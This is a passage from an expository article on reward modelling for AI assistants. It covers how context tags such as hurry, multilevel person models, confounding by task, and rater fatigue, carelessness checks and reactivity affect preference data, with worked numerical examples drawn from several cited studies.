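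In the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% preference for the short answer corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A 30% preference corresponds to ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. The average of the two gaps is 0.27, but the pooled preference of 55% corresponds to ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. These differ because pooling averages the probabilities, and the curve that links gaps to probabilities flattens towards its ends. Widening a gap from 0 to 2 raises the probability by 38 percentage points, while widening it from 2 to 4 adds only 10. Very strong preferences therefore count for less in pooled data than they would in an average of the gaps.

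Here the difference is small, but it can change which answer wins. Suppose the person is hurried on only 30% of occasions and then chooses the short answer 99% of the time, compared with 25% otherwise. The average gap is 0.3 × 4.60 + 0.7 × (−1.10), or 0.61, which favours the short answer. The pooled probability is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 47%, which favours the detailed one, because pooling gives too little weight to a strong preference that applies less often than a mild one. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same problem between people, using an imaginary chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training on users' choices makes it mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them.

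With three or more answers, the result also depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Suppose the hurried reader also sees a poor version of the detailed answer, which always loses to the good version and loses to the short answer 55% of the time. The short answer wins 55% of its comparisons. The good detailed answer wins 45% against the short one and 100% against the poor version, so it averages 72.5%. It now gets the highest reward, although the reader still chooses the short answer over it 55% of the time.

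Siththaranjan and colleagues address this problem with a reward model that estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded affects people's choices. But the assistant still needs a tag to know whether the person asking now is in a hurry.

### Three sources of tags

| Source | What it records well | Typical errors | Available in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
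| The person's report | Hurry, mood, goals, what is at stake | Different standards, skipped questions, a report about the wrong moment | Only if the assistant asks or the user mentions it |
| Device sensors | Time, place, movement, sound | A correct reading with a wrong interpretation, gaps in recording | Yes, on the same devices and with permission |
| Inference from the conversation | Task, topic, stated limits, tone | Wrong guesses about whatever the user left out | Yes, in every chat |

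Only the person can say directly whether they feel hurried. But "hurried" may mean having five minutes to one participant and having until the end of the day to another, and someone who rates an answer after a deadline has passed may report how they feel while rating it rather than how they felt before the deadline. Once deployed, the assistant would also have to ask before answering, which would delay people who are short of time.

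A developer could instead ask paid annotators to imagine being in a hurry. Recommender-system researchers have used imagined situations to predict food preferences. In *Context-Aware Users' Preference Models by Integrating Real and Supposed Situation Data*, Ono, Takishima and colleagues (2008) point out that ratings from real situations are expensive and scarce, while ratings from imagined ones are plentiful but may differ from real ones. They combined a few real-situation ratings with many imagined-situation ratings, and their predictions improved significantly. In a follow-up, *Context-Aware Preference Model Based on a Study of Difference* (2009), they asked people the same question in both a real and an imagined situation and modelled the difference. The same approach could work for AI answers, with a small experience-sampling study used to correct a large set of ratings from imagined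 situations. It is not known whether people can imagine a deadline as well as they can imagine hunger.

Sensors require no effort from the person, but they raise privacy problems of their own. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for smart glasses and a phone that offers help unasked. Location, motion and sound sensors run all the time, but the camera records at a high rate only when the other sensors suggest it's worthwhile, because constant video would use too much power. When the researchers lowered the video rate, the system missed more of the moments when the wearer needed help, mostly while the wearer was moving through changing surroundings. Existing language models given descriptions of the sensor data sometimes offered help that nobody needed and sometimes missed moments when it was needed. Even a perfect reading can mislead, because a phone can detect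 that its owner is at a railway station without detecting whether the train leaves in two minutes or in an hour.

Inferring context from the conversation needs no extra equipment, and a message like "I have five minutes" makes hurry easy to detect. Mood is harder to infer because the feeling a text expresses may differ from what its writer feels. To check guesses about mood, researchers need the writers' own ratings, which a recent competition provided. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes the competition's data, which consist of essays and feeling words that American service workers wrote over several years, each with the writer's rating of how pleasant and how energetic they felt. A developer could likewise check guesses about hurry against writers' own ratings.

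Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested how much inferred context helps a reward model predict people's choices. They took 1,000 choices that people had made between chatbot answers on a public website, and had GPT-4 write a plausible context for each from the prompt and the two answers. Their reward model predicted 78.1% of the choices with this context and 77.2% without it. The gain of less than one point suggests that contexts guessed from the text alone added little that the reward model couldn't already infer. When GPT-4 was also given the person's choice, the figure rose to 90.9%, but that result is far too optimistic for real use because such a context can reveal the choice.

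How accurate must a guess be? In the example of the hurried reader, a wrong tag leads to the less suitable answer, which satisfies the person 20% of the time when they are hurried and 30% when they are not, an average of 25%. If the tag is correct with probability q in both situations, an assistant that trusts it satisfies the person this often:

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q)

At q = 0.8 the result is 65%. At q = 0.6 it is 55%, the same as without any tag, and at lower values of q the assistant would do better to ignore the tag. A reward model trained on tags with the same error rate would learn to ignore them, because they would predict too little. The danger is that a developer trains the reward model on people's own reports and then gives it guesses in use. Collecting both during the study is safer, because the developer can check the guesses against the reports and train the reward model on the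 kind of tag it will receive in use.

### Putting the context into the reward

A context-conditioned reward model scores an answer for a given prompt and context:

P(A preferred to B in context c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(prompt, A, c) − r(prompt, B, c))))

The simplest way to build a reward model that uses context tags is to write the tag as a sentence before the prompt and train as usual. In the hurried-reader example, the model should learn a reward gap of 1.39 with the tag "in a hurry" and −0.85 with "not in a hurry".

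A comparison depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so a tag matters for comparisons only when it changes that difference. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which the best length for an answer depends on whether the task is a summary or a piece of creative writing.

Pitis and colleagues tested whether reward models can learn such reversals. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs, where the first answer to a prompt is better in one context and the second is better in another. In one pair, a student wants an essay defending pineapple on pizza, either for a nutrition class or for a business competition. In a small check, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels. Without the context, every model's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the context, an ordinary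 reward model reached 74.9%, and the same model reached 96.2% after training on such examples.

Training also made the reward model better at following unusual instructions. When Pitis and colleagues told the ordinary reward model to rate answers at random, it still matched people's original choices 66.7% of the time, so it was largely ignoring the context. After training, the figure fell to 53.5%. However, these contexts are much more informative than most tags. "For a business competition" nearly specifies what the essay should contain, but with a tag like "in a hurry", the reward model has to learn what hurried people want.

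The paper also divides the possible error into two parts. If c is the true context and ĉ is the one the system assumes, then:

total error ≤ error of the predicted gap in c + difference between the predicted gaps in c and ĉ

Suppose the reward model predicts a reward gap between two responses of 1.10 for a hurried reader and −0.70 for an unhurried one. The reader is hurried and the true gap is 1.39, but the system assumes the reader is unhurried and uses −0.70, an error of 2.09. Of that error, 1.80 comes from the wrong tag and 0.29 comes from the model's inaccurate prediction for hurried readers. More ratings would reduce only the 0.29.

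### Adding the person

People differ in how they respond to the same situation. A multilevel model represents this by dividing the reward into a part that everyone shares and parts for the context, the person and the combination of the two:

r(prompt, answer, context, person) = shared + context + person + person-by-context

Each of the four terms is a function of the prompt and the answer. The gaps between the short and the detailed answer might break down as follows. The totals are the hurried reader's, and the parts are invented.

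| Part of the reward gap | Hurried | Not hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Shared: what people prefer on average | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Context: how hurry changes this for everyone | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| Person: this reader's general taste for short answers | +0.37 | +0.37 |
| Person-by-context: this reader's stronger reaction to hurry | +0.52 | −0.52 |
| Total | 1.39 | −0.85 |

The person term corresponds to the trait, and the context and person-by-context terms cover the part of the state that the tags record. For a new user, the last two terms start at zero, which leaves gaps of 0.50 and −0.70. The assistant would give this reader the right kind of answer in each situation before they had rated anything.

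Some existing systems include only some of these terms. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a reward model that receives a summary of the user's long-term tastes, such as a liking for statistics. This is effectively a person term without the situation. *P-GenRM* (2026) comes closer to a person-by-context term. Its reward model uses the user's history to write a persona for the current scenario, then scores the answers against that persona.

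### Combinations that hardly ever occur

Five kinds of task, three levels of time pressure, four places and three moods make 180 combinations, so someone who answers 70 rating requests leaves at least 110 combinations without a rating. Recommender systems have long had this problem. *Interpreting Contextual Effects By Contextual Modeling In Recommender Systems* (2017) includes a dataset from an app that suggests attractions and restaurants in South Tyrol, in which 325 users gave 2,354 ratings to 249 items. That is about seven ratings per user and less than 3% of the possible user-item pairs, even before dividing the ratings by context.

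A developer could ignore individual differences and use everyone's average for each context, or use only the person's own ratings. The average is wrong for anyone unusual, and a handful of personal ratings is too noisy. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives the person's own ratings more weight as they accumulate:

estimate = (n × person's share + k × everyone's share) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings the person has given in that context, and k depends on how much people differ. If they differ a lot, k is small and the person's own ratings soon carry most of the weight. A multilevel model effectively estimates k from the data.

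Suppose hurried people choose the short answer 60% of the time on average, and k is 10. A new participant has chosen it in all four of their hurried ratings. Their own rate is 100%, but four ratings are too few to make that figure believable, and partial pooling gives (4 + 6) / 14, or 71%. After 40 hurried ratings, 32 of them for the short answer, the estimate is (32 + 6) / 50, or 76%, close to their own rate of 80%.

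The same idea applies to combinations of tags. The model can start with 15 effects, one for each task, level of time pressure, place and mood, and add them up instead of learning a separate preference for each of the 180 combinations. It then adds an extra effect for a combination only where there are enough ratings to support it.

Another method is to look for a few patterns that explain many of the effects of context. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses a reward with a table of weights, where each weight determines how one feature of the person's context changes the value of one feature of the answer. With 20 context features and 1,000 answer features, the full table has 20,000 weights. If three patterns are enough to describe the table, it can be stored as about 3,000 numbers.

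Research on robots suggests another way to reduce the amount of feedback needed. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) argues that a change of context often changes only how important a preference is. Someone may always prefer a robot to put safety before speed, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The paper's method learns the stable preference separately from its changing importance, and 12 people used it to teach a robot their own preferences. Similarly, the hurried reader might always value both brevity and completeness, and hurry might change only how much each one matters. It is unknown whether most preferences about AI answers work this way.

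### Is it the hurry or the task?

People ask for different things in different situations, so a tag can predict their choices without being the reason for them. Suppose the reader chooses the short answer 90% of the time for emails and 20% of the time for explanations, whether or not they are hurried. If six out of seven of their hurried requests are for emails, they choose the short answer in 6/7 × 0.9 + 1/7 × 0.2, or 80%, of hurried ratings. If only one in seven of their unhurried requests is for an email, they choose it in 30% of unhurried ratings. These are the same percentages as in the original example.

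A reward model given only the hurry tag would learn to score short answers higher for hurried readers. It would do this even when a reader urgently needs an explanation, though readers in that situation want the short answer only 20% of the time.

Statisticians call this confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe it for feedback from people who write their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Asking the same people repeatedly removes part of the problem, because a developer can compare feedback from the same expert at different times. Repetition doesn't help when the task changes along with the person's situation, as it does for the hurried reader.

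The remedy is to record the task as well and compare hurried with unhurried ratings of the same kind of task. This requires some ratings of every combination, which statisticians call overlap. Of 70 ratings by this reader, half hurried, only five would be hurried ratings of explanations and five unhurried ratings of emails. Without any overlap, more data of the same kind would never separate the effect of hurry from the effect of the task.

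Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on an altered version of Anthropic's HH dataset, telling each model whether to judge answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. One part of the dataset contains ordinary requests, judged for helpfulness, and the other contains harmful requests, judged for harmlessness. An earlier project had added synthetic labels so that every pair of answers had a judgment by both standards. When the standard always matched the type of request in training, all three models did well on new examples with the same match, but their accuracy fell below 55% when the test reversed the match. An ordinary test on data similar to the training data would have missed this failure. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched examples. Two designs that kept the features of the text separate from the standard did better than the simplest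 one, but only when the training data included some mismatched examples.

A developer can create overlap by occasionally showing participants a randomly chosen prepared prompt, whatever their situation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random assignment of prompts and answers as the gold standard. But a hurried person has no real use for an explanation they didn't ask for, so these ratings lose some of the realism that makes experience sampling attractive. A sensible compromise is to use mostly participants' own prompts, plus a small share of randomly assigned ones as a check.

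### How well assistants use context

Even a reward model with perfect tags would be of limited use if the assistant it trains can't act on them. Three recent studies test whether assistants can, and all supply the context or the preferences as text.

In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) created 756 histories of a simulated user talking to an assistant. In one, a researcher wants papers to emphasise classical methods when working with Dr. Chen but computational ones when working with Dr. Park. Each history has eight past sessions, in which the user reveals such preferences through complaints and corrections, followed by a new request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the material. Human annotators checked that the preferences could be inferred, and the team revised about 9% of the histories.

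The task was to infer which preference applied to the new request. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered 64.6% of the details of the right preference, and only 49.1% of the details it named were correct. When the models received only the relevant sessions, their combined scores rose by about 18 to 30 points. Finding the right context was therefore a large part of the difficulty. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's poor results, 86% of the errors came from using a preference from a different situation. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

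*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) removed the search for the right preference and tested much newer models. Its data are also synthetic, with 1,227 pairs of situations written by GPT-5.5. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations of a pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market stall. In one situation they can afford hand-poured coffee, and in the other they have only enough credit for coffee from the urn.

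Eight models chose from four prepared replies in one test, then wrote their own answers in a second. A pair counts as a success only if both answers suit their situations. The table shows four of the eight models, including the best and the worst.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
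| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The eight models' success rates for written answers ranged from 3.6% to 18.3%. Claude Opus 5 chose the right coffee in both situations, but when it wrote its own answer for the user with little credit, it told them to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

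The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the scoring rules differ. Another language model judged the written answers, and even subtle use of the preference in the wrong situation counted as a failure. The researchers also left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as one recommendation if the user is alone and another if they have company, although such an answer could be quite good in practice. The judge sometimes detected a preference that the assistant had never seen, presumably by coincidence. But coincidence explains only a small part of the failures, because average use of the preference in the wrong situation, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 8 to 16 when the assistant had no access to the preference and 65 to 84 when it did. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 17.9% to 26.8%.

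Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, looked for the cause in smaller open models, using existing benchmarks. When they asked Gemma-4-31B only whether each preference applied, it correctly rejected 99% of those that didn't apply on one benchmark. When they asked it to write an answer, another model scored the presence of those same preferences at 9.44 out of 10. Merely telling a model that it would also have to write an answer made it more likely to decide that a preference applied, although it could still distinguish preferences that applied from those that didn't about as well as before. Subtracting a fixed amount from the model's score for "apply" reduced the problem while largely keeping the preferences that belonged in the answer.

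This is fairly encouraging for reward models, which compare finished answers rather than write them. Their task is closer to choosing a prepared reply, which most models in *PairPref* did much better. A reward model that uses tags correctly might therefore train an assistant not to apply preferences everywhere. None of the three studies tested this.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a reward model trained on repeated, tagged ratings with one trained on one-off annotation. Several recent projects include parts of such a study. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days, but used the data to study how the conversations affected people. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) uses a language model to decide which experience-sampling questions to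 ask and when, without training anything on a reward. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), which tests assistants on synthetic conversations, recommends a study that follows real users over time.

The closest training comparison is between feedback from real chats and conventional annotation. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a public collection of chatbot conversations and judge from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. In a sample, about 82% of the messages showed neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers discarded the unclear cases and trained reward models on 186,000 answers, each scored from 1 to 4 for satisfaction.

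They tested the larger of their two models against eight existing reward models, which had mostly learned from annotated pairs of answers.

| Test | Trained on real chats | Existing reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human preferences | 62.5% | 59.2% to 64.6% |
| Recognising correct answers | 65.6% | 60.6% to 64.4% |
| Hard cases with misleading style or length | 69.7% | 42.1% to 62.8% |
| A general benchmark (RewardBench) | 86.0% | 84.8% to 95.1% |

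Feedback from real use can therefore produce a competitive reward model. But the reward models were built on different language models, so the results can't show how much of any difference is due to the feedback. The data also lack context tags and planned repeat ratings from the same people. Training on the same amount of data from ten times as many users gave better results, as expected for a shared reward model.

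The study also found that users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a harmful request, a problem that developers of tagged feedback would probably share. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that came from such complaints, a tiny fraction of the data. Without that correction, the smaller model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal was 28.5% instead of 90.4%. A tag such as "in a hurry" would not have prevented this, since the complaints were sincere.

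A direct test would train four reward models from the same language model, spending the same amount on each kind of data. The first would learn from one-off annotations, the second from repeated ratings without their context tags, the third from the same ratings with their tags, and the fourth from those ratings with the tags shuffled, so that each rating carries a tag from another occasion. The developer would then compare how well the models predict later ratings, made in real use by people whose data was kept out of training. If the fourth model did as well as the third, any improvement from adding tags would not come from what they record about the situation.

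## Rater fatigue and other effects of being asked repeatedly

A person's ratings from different days are comparable only if the person rates in much the same way each day. But by the fiftieth rating request, a participant has answered the same questions 49 times, which can change their answers. Context tags don't correct for this change and may hide it. If most of someone's hurried ratings come in the last week of a study, a reward model could learn to associate hurry with changes caused by boredom with the study. Nearly all the evidence about these changes comes from text annotation and from psychological research on moods and health.

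### Four changes in a rater

Suppose a participant rates a flattering answer 4 out of 5 and a blunter, more useful one 3. If they rated both answers again later, four kinds of change could affect the scores.

| Change | New scores | Trace in the data | Does one-off annotation have it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness within a session | 3 and 3 | Answers become more uniform towards the end of a session and recover after a break | Yes, probably more, since sessions are longer |
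| Declining effort over weeks | 3 and 3 | Answers become faster and more uniform from week to week, and a night's sleep doesn't help | Yes, if the same annotators work for weeks |
| Changed use of the scale | 3 and 2 | All scores move together, but the order of the answers stays the same | Yes, over a long batch |
| Reactivity | 2 and 3 | The person still answers carefully, but prefers different answers from people whom nobody has questioned | Less, though instructions also affect what annotators notice |

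In the last row, questions about flattery have made the participant notice it. This is an example of reactivity, in which being asked changes a person's views or behaviour and can therefore alter even a sincere rating.

The change in scale doesn't affect a reward model that learns from comparisons, because the flattering answer still wins the comparison. Tiredness and low effort shrink the reward difference towards zero, and reactivity can reverse it. All four effects can mislead a developer who compares average scores from different weeks, for instance to see whether an update improved the assistant.

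Experience sampling tires participants less within a session, since each request takes perhaps a minute, but it runs for longer, so their effort has more time to decline. A developer can monitor both effects by showing participants a few prepared pairs of answers at random points in each session and each week. Participants' own chats are less suitable for this because what they ask the AI also changes over time.

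### Three annotators and 3,565 tweets

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the exact time of every label in a project that lasted from March to May. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets, then labelled seven batches of 500. Each student labelled each tweet once, so this is one-off annotation, although the same students did it for weeks.

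Agreement between the students (Randolph's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. If the formula counted all five labels, two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Agreement over the whole dataset was 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent, so anyone who calculated only the overall figure would have missed the decline.

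The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in the practice batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

But runs also occur by chance. In the final dataset, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If these labels came in random order, the next label would match the current one with probability 0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43², or 0.38, and the average run would be 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.6 labels. Someone who calls 55% of tweets neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive would average runs of nearly 1.8 labels, even if they paid attention to every tweet.

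A change in how students used the labels could explain both trends. Disagreements between negative and neutral were the most common, with 1,448 cases, compared with 420 for the next pair. If one student gradually began to label mildly critical tweets neutral, their runs of identical labels would lengthen and their agreement with the others would fall, even if they stayed alert. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch would show how long the runs should be by chance, but Abdulmumin and colleagues don't report this comparison.

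Their strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet.

| Time from first to last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and interpreted borderline tweets similarly. They also note that the fifth batch coincided with university tests and deadlines, and that the gaps in the last batch averaged more than 20 days.

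The early agreement of 0.98 is suspiciously high. The students supposedly worked independently and could not see each other's labels, yet they stayed within a minute of one another on 901 tweets and agreed on almost all of them, including tweets near a boundary that the paper calls ambiguous. Perhaps they sat together and talked. If so, conversation inflated the early agreement, and part of the later decline was a return to independent judgment.

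Working faster does not seem to explain the decline in agreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest drop in time came while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

With three people, the study can show that a decline is possible and that timestamps can reveal it, but not how common such declines are. If each student's runs were equally likely to lengthen or shorten, all three students' runs would lengthen one time in eight. Labelling more tweets would measure each student's trend more precisely but wouldn't make three students from one university more representative.

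Low effort can have causes other than fatigue. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year. The group that was paid hourly and got feedback directly from the researchers spent more time on the work and did it better than the external group, which was paid per task and got feedback through an intermediary.

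### What weeks of questions do to answers

In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) review how the quality of experience-sampling data in psychology changes during a study. They chose their examples to show what can go wrong, and they stress that many studies may not have these problems.

The clearest change is that people answer faster. In a study of 706 adults who received up to 42 rating requests in a week, the time needed to answer fell by 32%, with most of the drop over the first nine requests. Much of this speedup is probably harmless, since people who know the questions no longer need to read them carefully.

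The evidence for careless responding is more limited. Stone and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ulitzsch, Nestler and colleagues, in which the frequency of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 requests in seven days. They also cite a 2021 study by Ganzach and Bulmash, in which people's daily reports of mood and stress became less varied over time. The evidence that answers drift towards neutral comes from a small study by Wang and colleagues (2024), who interviewed young adults after a year of experience sampling. This evidence is weaker than a measured change in the answers because it relies on participants' descriptions of how they answered.

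Comparisons of self-reports with objective measurements give mixed results. In a 2021 study by Verbeij and colleagues, adolescents' reports of their time on social media matched the measured time less well as the study went on. But a 2025 study by Hernandez and colleagues found that answers became faster with little change in quality.

An increase in carelessness from 3% to 8% would have little effect on a reward model if the careless answers were random. Suppose attentive people prefer answer A 75% of the time and careless people choose at random. The observed preference for A falls from 74.3% (0.97 × 0.75 + 0.03 × 0.5) to 73% (0.92 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.5), and the best-fitting reward difference falls from 1.06 to 0.99. Carelessness would do more damage if most of it came from a few prolific raters, or if careless people usually picked the longer answer.

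Changes in how people use a scale can affect everyone. Stone and colleagues describe initial elevation, in which people report more of something at the start of a study for no apparent reason. One group of researchers found it for negative moods in four studies, but a later analysis of several studies found little consistent evidence of it. Stone and colleagues also describe a 1996 experiment in which people who repeatedly answered questions about anxiety came to set a higher standard for calling themselves anxious. Strong experiences can have a similar effect. Someone whose assistant has just deleted an important file may rate a slightly clumsy reply 4 out of 5 instead of 2, because they now have something much worse to compare it with.

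If a developer gives everyone the old model in the first week and the new one in the second, any change in how people use the scale will look like a difference between the models. Randomly choosing who gets which model each day avoids this problem.

### How checks mistake steady opinions for carelessness

Researchers usually check for careless responding in four ways, each of which can also flag an attentive rater with a stable opinion.

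Response time is the easiest to measure. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (2026) discarded answers that took less than 650 milliseconds, which removed 0.89% of the momentary answers. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* (2024) tested its limit of one second per question by comparing ratings of opposite feelings. People who feel anxious should usually report feeling less relaxed, but in questionnaires answered at or below the limit, the two ratings were practically unrelated (the correlation was −0.04). Only 44 of 33,626 questionnaires were answered that quickly.

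A limit that low is unlikely to catch many attentive people, but a much higher one could. A developer might set a higher limit for choosing between AI answers because reading two 200-word answers takes 100 seconds at 240 words a minute. But someone who always wants the shorter answer can see which one it is immediately, and someone rating a chat they have just finished has already read the answer. It is therefore better to compare a person's speed with their own usual speed for the same kind of task.

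Identical answers in a row are more ambiguous. If a satisfied user gives their assistant 4 out of 5 on 80% of occasions, their next five ratings will all be 4 about a third of the time. Five random taps on a five-point scale will all match less than 0.2% of the time. A rule that flags five identical ratings in a row would often flag the satisfied user and almost never flag someone tapping at random.

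The student study found that anxiety and relaxation were perfectly correlated (1.00) in questionnaires with almost no variation between answers. This is not strong evidence of carelessness, because the correlation is almost mathematically guaranteed when people give every question nearly the same score. A 7 for both would be odd, but a person who feels neither anxious nor relaxed could sensibly choose the middle for both. The share of questionnaires flagged also depends on how little variation counts as suspicious. A strict limit flagged 0.7% and a looser one 10.1%.

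*Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* (2025), an analysis that combined several studies, classified a much higher share of answers, 55.71%, as careless, apparently because they were so uniform. Answers became more uniform over time, although the response rate did not fall. Boredom could explain the uniformity, but the questions were about mental sharpness, fatigue and stress, so people whose days are much alike should also give similar answers.

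Repeating items can expose random choices, especially when the left and right answers swap places. But someone who consistently thinks two answers are equally good will look inconsistent if they have to choose one each time. Repetition also won't identify someone who gives everything a 4 without reading it, because their ratings will be perfectly consistent.

An attention check is an item with a prescribed response, such as "choose 2 here". Someone who has filled in the same form 40 times may stop reading its wording and fail the check while still thinking about the answer they are rating. Stone and colleagues suggest that attention checks might also keep people more engaged, but people who start watching for trick questions may not pay more attention to the AI's answers.

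When few ratings are careless, even a fairly accurate check for carelessness produces many false alarms. If 5% of ratings are careless, and a check catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the careful ones, it flags 13.5% of all ratings (4% careless plus 9.5% careful). Only about 30% of the flagged ratings are then careless. Deleting them all would remove mostly careful ratings and could make satisfied users seem rarer than they are.

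A developer can test a check, such as one that flags people for fast or uniform ratings, before relying on it. For example, some rating requests could include a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong or unrelated to the question. If the flagged people still choose the better answer nearly every time, the developer should keep their ratings.

### When many raters are under the same strain

These checks look for raters who have stopped paying attention. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain may also change which answers attentive raters prefer. They suspect that people who work for a long time in distressing conditions come to favour replies that immediately comfort and validate the user but delay practical advice. The paper proposes an audit but has no results yet.

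Their argument starts from a simple formula:

observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the probability that unstrained raters prefer the comforting reply, f is the share of ratings made under strain, and δ is how much strain changes that probability. In one of the paper's examples, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15. If unstrained raters have no preference (p₀ = 0.50), the observed preference for the comforting reply is 0.53.

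With 1,000 independent ratings, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so this shift would be hard to detect. With 100,000, it is about 0.3 points. The larger dataset makes the wrong figure, 53%, look very certain without removing the bias.

Raters who work for the same company may also share managers, schedules and disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, those judgments provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The estimate is then less precise, but the average shift is still three points. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among such raters.

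Training can enlarge a small shift. A change from 50% to 53% raises the comforting reply's reward by 0.12 relative to the alternative. In the idealised training that the paper analyses, this multiplies the reply's relative odds by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. That factor is about 3.3 if λ is 0.1, but only 1.13 if λ is 1.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only what would happen if strain pushed raters in one direction. The reports of distress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite come mostly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material, rather than from people who compare AI answers. Their prediction that strained people favour comfort relies on psychological theories about how people seek support. It seems just as possible that tired raters become impatient with emotional replies, or that different people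 react in opposite ways.

The most direct test they suggest is to compare raters under induced stress with raters in a neutral condition. If the hypothesis is right, the stressed group should choose validating replies more often when a prompt concerns grief or loneliness, but not when it asks for a fact. Such a study would need ethical review because it deliberately upsets people. Companies could also check their existing data for signs such as preferences that drift during a session as disturbing prompts accumulate, or that shift among many raters at once. Finding no drift after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions would count against the hypothesis.

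Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have also planned a pilot study that measures the emotional style of three versions of a public model. The pilot would test whether their measurements work, but not whether raters' strain caused any differences.

Collecting ratings from the same people in calm and stressful periods would help, provided the context tags record whether the stressed rater is a user or an annotator. An upset user may want comfort, and an assistant should probably learn that. An annotator still upset by yesterday's material is choosing a reply for someone else, so their distress should not influence the model.

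### When the questions change the person

In the clearest example of reactivity to rating AI, the repeated questions made one user of the BITE browser extension warier of flattery. This participant concluded that they "shouldn't take every feedback too high". Gebreegziabher and colleagues report that participants also filled in a daily survey about their use of language models, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Another participant said the study had made them more aware of their AI use, while a third wrote one day that there had been "nothing too thought provoking".

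The first participant may well have become a better judge of flattery. That would make their ratings more useful for training a model not to flatter, but less useful for predicting how ordinary users, who aren't questioned every day, will react to flattery.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. The best pooled estimates are for physical activity, where digital measurement seems to make people about 0.3 standard deviations more active. But much of this research used step counters and similar devices, and walking more is an obvious response to having one's steps counted. The equivalent response for someone rating an AI answer is unclear. *Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life* (2025) notes that results from experience sampling conflict and that the lack of proper control groups rules out firm conclusions.

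*Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (2024) found that participants' emotional clarity (how well they understood their own feelings) increased by about the same amount however often they received questions. The paper had predicted that more frequent questions would produce a larger increase, as would be expected if answering them caused it. Either a few questions a day are enough to cause the increase, or something else caused it.

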